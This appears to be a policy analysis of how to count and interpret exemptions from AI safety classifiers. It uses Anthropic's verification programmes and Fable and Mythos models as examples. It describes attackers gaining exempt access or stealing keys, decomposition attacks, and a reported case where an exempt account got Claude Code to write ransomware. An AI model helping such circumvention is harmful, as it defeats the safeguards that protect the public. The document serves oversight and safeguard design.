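Plant operators intend a bypass to end when the repair or test is finished, but AI exemptions without an end date can accumulate. If a developer approves 20 organisations a month and none of them leave, it has 240 exempt organisations after one year and 480 after two. The count doubles in the second year even though the developer approves applications at the same rate and with the same care. If organisations instead leave after a year on average, the count levels off at about 240.

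Approvals can also jump for administrative reasons. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access, the middle tier of its Cyber Verification Program, within two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer. If it hired more reviewers to clear the backlog, the number of approvals could rise sharply even if the eligibility rules stayed the same.

The number of users can also grow while the number of organisations stays the same. Administrators can add people after approval without applying again, though in the upper two tiers they can add only members of the team named in the application. If ten organisations with 20 users each grew to the Red Team limit of 75, the total would rise from 200 users to 750 without any new approvals.

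Developers could fix most of this by approving exemptions for fixed terms and publishing separate counts of new approvals, renewals and endings, for users as well as organisations.

### Attackers can seek out an exemption

Bypassing a trip doesn't cause a control valve to stick, but an attacker may apply for an exemption from an AI safeguard or steal an exempt user's credentials. The danger from exemptions therefore depends heavily on how well the developer keeps attackers from getting exempt access.

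Suppose 1,000 honest people and 10 attackers apply for exemptions. Under strict vetting, the developer approves 950 of the honest applicants and one attacker. Under looser vetting, it approves all 1,000 and five attackers. The number of exempt users rises by less than 6 per cent, from 951 to 1,005, but the number of exempt attackers rises from one to five. If the developer had instead kept the strict vetting and attracted another 1,000 honest applicants, the number of exempt users would have nearly doubled, with still only one attacker.

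Publishing the share of applications approved would help, since in this example it rises from 94 to 99.5 per cent when the vetting loosens. A more direct check would be to hire an outside firm to submit false applications and report how many are approved.

Stolen credentials are a different problem because the vetted user may be honest. The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) reports a case described by METR, in which an attacker got past the login on an agentic app, obtained an API key and used $600,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that developers bill for) over three weeks. Nothing indicates that the key was exempt from any safeguard, but an exempt key could be stolen the same way. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys might have shortened such a theft, unless the attacker could use the same flaw to get each new key. On its API console,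 Anthropic requires organisations in the upper two tiers to turn off API keys.

More exempt organisations give thieves more targets. If each one has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing credentials to someone who misuses them, the chance of at least one such theft is 33 per cent with 40 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. But if better security cuts each organisation's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance with 200 organisations is 18 per cent, so the count would have risen fivefold while the risk of a theft fell by almost half.

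### What an exemption unlocks

Two developers could each exempt 100 organisations and face very different risks if one exempts hospital security teams that analyse malware and the other exempts firms that write exploits. An exemption's importance can also change over time.

In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic proposes a jailbreak rating scale that could be adapted to exemptions. The rating depends partly on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do. For example, a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, rates zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious if the model had found the flaw before any other tool could.

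An exemption can become less important as freely available models catch up, but it can also become more important without anyone approving it again. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier of the program includes the company's most capable models and new ones "moving forward". The same organisations can do more with each release, while the number of exemptions stays the same.

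A developer that weights exemptions by capability would therefore have to recalculate the weights whenever it releases a model.

### A stricter classifier can create exemptions

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how one security researcher became exempt. In April 2026, Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The safeguards blocked the request, and the error message linked to the application for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later. The number of exempt users rose by one because the safeguards had blocked a fairly ordinary question.

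Suppose 100 people with ordinary accounts want dangerous help, and the classifier stops 90 of them. One in every 1,000 exempt users also wants dangerous help, and nothing stops that person. The developer then makes one of three changes.

| Situation | Exempt users | Attackers helped through ordinary accounts | Attackers helped through looser safeguards | Total attackers helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
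| Starting point | 500 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Stricter classifier | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Narrower classifier | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| Permissive model replaces the exemptions | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

With the stricter classifier, the number of exemptions quadruples but the number of attackers who get help drops by more than half. With the narrower one, exemptions fall by 80 per cent but nearly twice as many attackers get help. Giving the 500 exempt users a permissive model removes them from a count of accounts with the classifier off, although they can do at least as much as before.

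The stricter classifier stops eight more attackers with ordinary accounts, but it also leads to 1,500 more exemptions. It reduces the risk only if vetting keeps misuse among the newly exempted users below 8 in 1,500, or about one in 190. Above that rate, the rise in exemptions comes with a rise in risk.

### The Fable 5 biology update

Anthropic's biology safeguards are a real case of a classifier becoming narrower. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An Anthropic representative quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks for harmless requests to decline.

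In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic's tests showed about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks. The company says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for the dangerous requests that either version missed. Suppose the old classifier caught 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one catches 150. That 85 per cent drop would involve no loss of protection if all ten were still among the 150. But if the new classifier dropped requests at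 random, the same drop would let eight or nine of the ten through.

Anthropic has also described the 85 per cent figure in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while the later Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is more reassuring, because a classifier that blocks fewer harmless questions has not necessarily become weaker. Random dropping is unlikely given how Anthropic rewrote the rules, but the company reduced its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A smaller margin leaves less room for error when an attacker disguises a dangerous request as a medical question.

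The update probably did little to reduce exemptions. It mostly helped patients, students and clinicians with everyday questions, who were unlikely to get an exemption meant for research. Professional biologists still needed one. By the end of August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, so the number of people with special access for biology was rising just after the public classifier had become narrower. A count of exemptions would not have shown the change to the classifier, which affected far more people.

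The cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 are a better example of the table's narrower classifier. Anthropic now lets ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, so someone who wanted only that no longer needs an exemption. The company says Claude Code users can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. In one place it describes this as 60 per cent fewer "false positives", but part of the reduction comes from allowing something it used to restrict. That policy change may well be right, since defenders can fix the flaws they find, but a false-positive rate would be easier to interpret if developers reported such changes separately.

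### Permissive models and renamed programmes

A developer that counted only Fable accounts with a classifier turned off would leave out everyone who uses Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

Products built on a permissive model are harder to classify. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes adding Mythos to existing defensive tools. Customers of such a tool benefit from looser safeguards but may not be able to ask the model whatever they like. Counting each customer as an exempt user would exaggerate the risk, but leaving the tool out would hide a route that an attacker might try to exploit. It makes sense to list each product once, with its traffic and what customers can make it do.

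Reorganising a programme can also change a count suddenly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that existing members of Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, will move to the Specialized Access tier of the Cyber Verification Program. About 200 organisations had Mythos access in June. If they all moved, the tier would grow by that number even if none of them could do anything new.

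Developers can avoid most of these problems by counting users by the loosest safeguards they can access, whatever the model or programme is called. They can also recalculate earlier figures whenever they rename or merge a programme.

### The case for exemptions

A developer could reduce its exemption count to zero by refusing every application, but this would not necessarily make people safer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that verified access can reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers.

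Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system. A classifier given only the text has to treat both people alike. Attackers can lie about their purpose in the chat, but an identity check or a biosafety certificate is much harder to fake.

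Wybitul therefore proposes dividing sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own form of verification. Basic facts would stay open to everyone. A moderately risky category might require an identity check, which costs under $2 per user, and a high-risk category might require a professional certificate. The system would check the user's credentials when it detected that an answer fell into a restricted category.

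When a model already refuses a question, verification gives honest users a way to get it answered. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. But any attacker who passed would get answers too, so it is more certain that users benefit than that risk does not rise.

To reduce harmful answers, developers have to restrict some questions that models currently answer. In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones and puts the answers together. Requiring verification for the innocent-looking questions too makes this much harder, but honest users then have to verify themselves to get answers that used to be freely available.

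Wybitul estimates that this burden would be small in biology. Even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85 per cent of queries would be affected. For comparison, existing classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5 per cent of queries. The two figures measure different burdens, since users can keep working with the model once verified, but not if their query is refused.

Nobody has tested the full proposal, and Wybitul acknowledges that it could expose users' identities or exclude researchers in countries without suitable certificates. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, which shows that access can depend on location as well as trustworthiness. But the argument seriously weakens the case for treating exemptions as a measure of danger. A developer that followed Wybitul's plan would restrict more questions and verify more people, so its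 number of exempt users would rise because its safeguards had become more extensive.

### How much useful work do safeguards block?

Anthropic argues that defenders need the best and most powerful tools to secure their systems. Its general models "block most cyber work", including legitimate penetration testing. The company says it can't yet tell legitimate testers from attackers well enough to allow this work for everyone. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests as a precaution, and it gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models.

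The best available measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance comes from a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent, while Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter safeguards, scored 55.8 per cent. When the cybersecurity safeguards activated, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over the task. The safeguards may therefore have prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do. Some of the gap could be due to chance, and the test may involve more security work than ordinary programming does.

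Other evidence shows that the problem is real but not how large it is. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average at launch, but that average covers all users, most of whom presumably don't work in security or biology. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that users had harmless requests blocked and some sessions stopped mid-task. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some life scientists. No developer seems to have published how many vulnerabilities went unfixed, or how many experiments were delayed, because a safeguard blocked the work.

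### Misuse by approved users

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a case in which an approved user deliberately caused harm. Helton's test comes closest. After Anthropic approved Helton's application, Claude Code wrote ransomware, which the programme's terms prohibited. Helton concluded that the restriction was more of a suggestion than a firm control and that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust".

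The test used an older model under an earlier version of the programme, and Helton did not report making the same request from an ordinary account, so it is unclear whether the exemption caused the result. A developer could easily repeat the test with both kinds of account. It could send prohibited requests from its own exempt test accounts each month and publish the share that the remaining safeguards stop, much as a plant runs proof tests on the protections still in service.

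A lack of known misuse is only modestly reassuring. If a developer monitored 1,000 exempt users perfectly for a year and found no misuse, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000. In the earlier example, the stricter classifier would stop being worthwhile at a rate of one in 190, or about 5 in 1,000, so the developer could be confident that it had helped. If monitoring caught only half of the misuse, the limit would rise to about 6 in 1,000, and the developer could no longer be confident of this. Zero data retention makes misuse even harder to detect.

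### Reading the count alongside other figures

A developer could check whether a change in the exemption count reflects a change in the classifier by running the same test requests, some dangerous and some harmless, on ordinary accounts every month. The share of dangerous requests blocked shows how much protection remains on most accounts, and the share of harmless requests blocked is the false-positive rate. The developer should also report the share of traffic that the classifier checks.

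If coverage stays the same, these figures help explain many changes in the count.

| Exemptions | Dangerous tests blocked | Harmless tests blocked | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | A stricter classifier is sending more honest users to the application form |
| Up | Same | Same | Demand has grown or vetting has loosened |
| Down | Same | Down | The classifier has become more accurate |
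| Down | Down | Down | The classifier is narrower and protects less |
| Down | Same | Same | Users have left or moved to another model or programme |

The second row deserves the most suspicion. If the classifier is unchanged and the number of exemptions rises, total risk rises too, unless the new users are very trustworthy or the developer has improved its vetting, security or monitoring. Results from false applications and tests on exempt accounts would help show whether these controls have improved.

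If the team that trains the classifier can see the test requests, the classifier may do well on those requests and poorly on new ones. An outside evaluator could keep the test requests secret and regularly replace some of them, running the old and new requests together for a month so that the results remain comparable.

Even with all of these figures, nobody would know how many exempt users intend harm. The developer could estimate a maximum, but the estimate would depend on how much misuse its monitoring detects. A count also leaves out the benefits of exemptions, so managers under pressure to reduce the count could turn away hospitals and vaccine researchers and report an improvement. Publishing how many qualified applicants are still waiting, and how long they have waited, would make the lost benefits harder to ignore.
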